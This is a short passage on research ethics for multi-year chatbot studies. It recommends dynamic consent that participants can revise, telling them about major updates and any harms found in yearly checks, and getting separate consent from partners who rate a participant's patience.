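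Mitchell and colleagues recommend replacing a single consent form with dynamic consent, which participants can revise during a study. Dynamic consent especially suits long chatbot trials, because someone who agreed to share conversations about recipes in the first year may be discussing a divorce in the third. The researchers would also need to tell participants about major updates and any harm found in the yearly checks. Partners who rate a participant's patience should give their own consent, since they are reporting on their own home life too.
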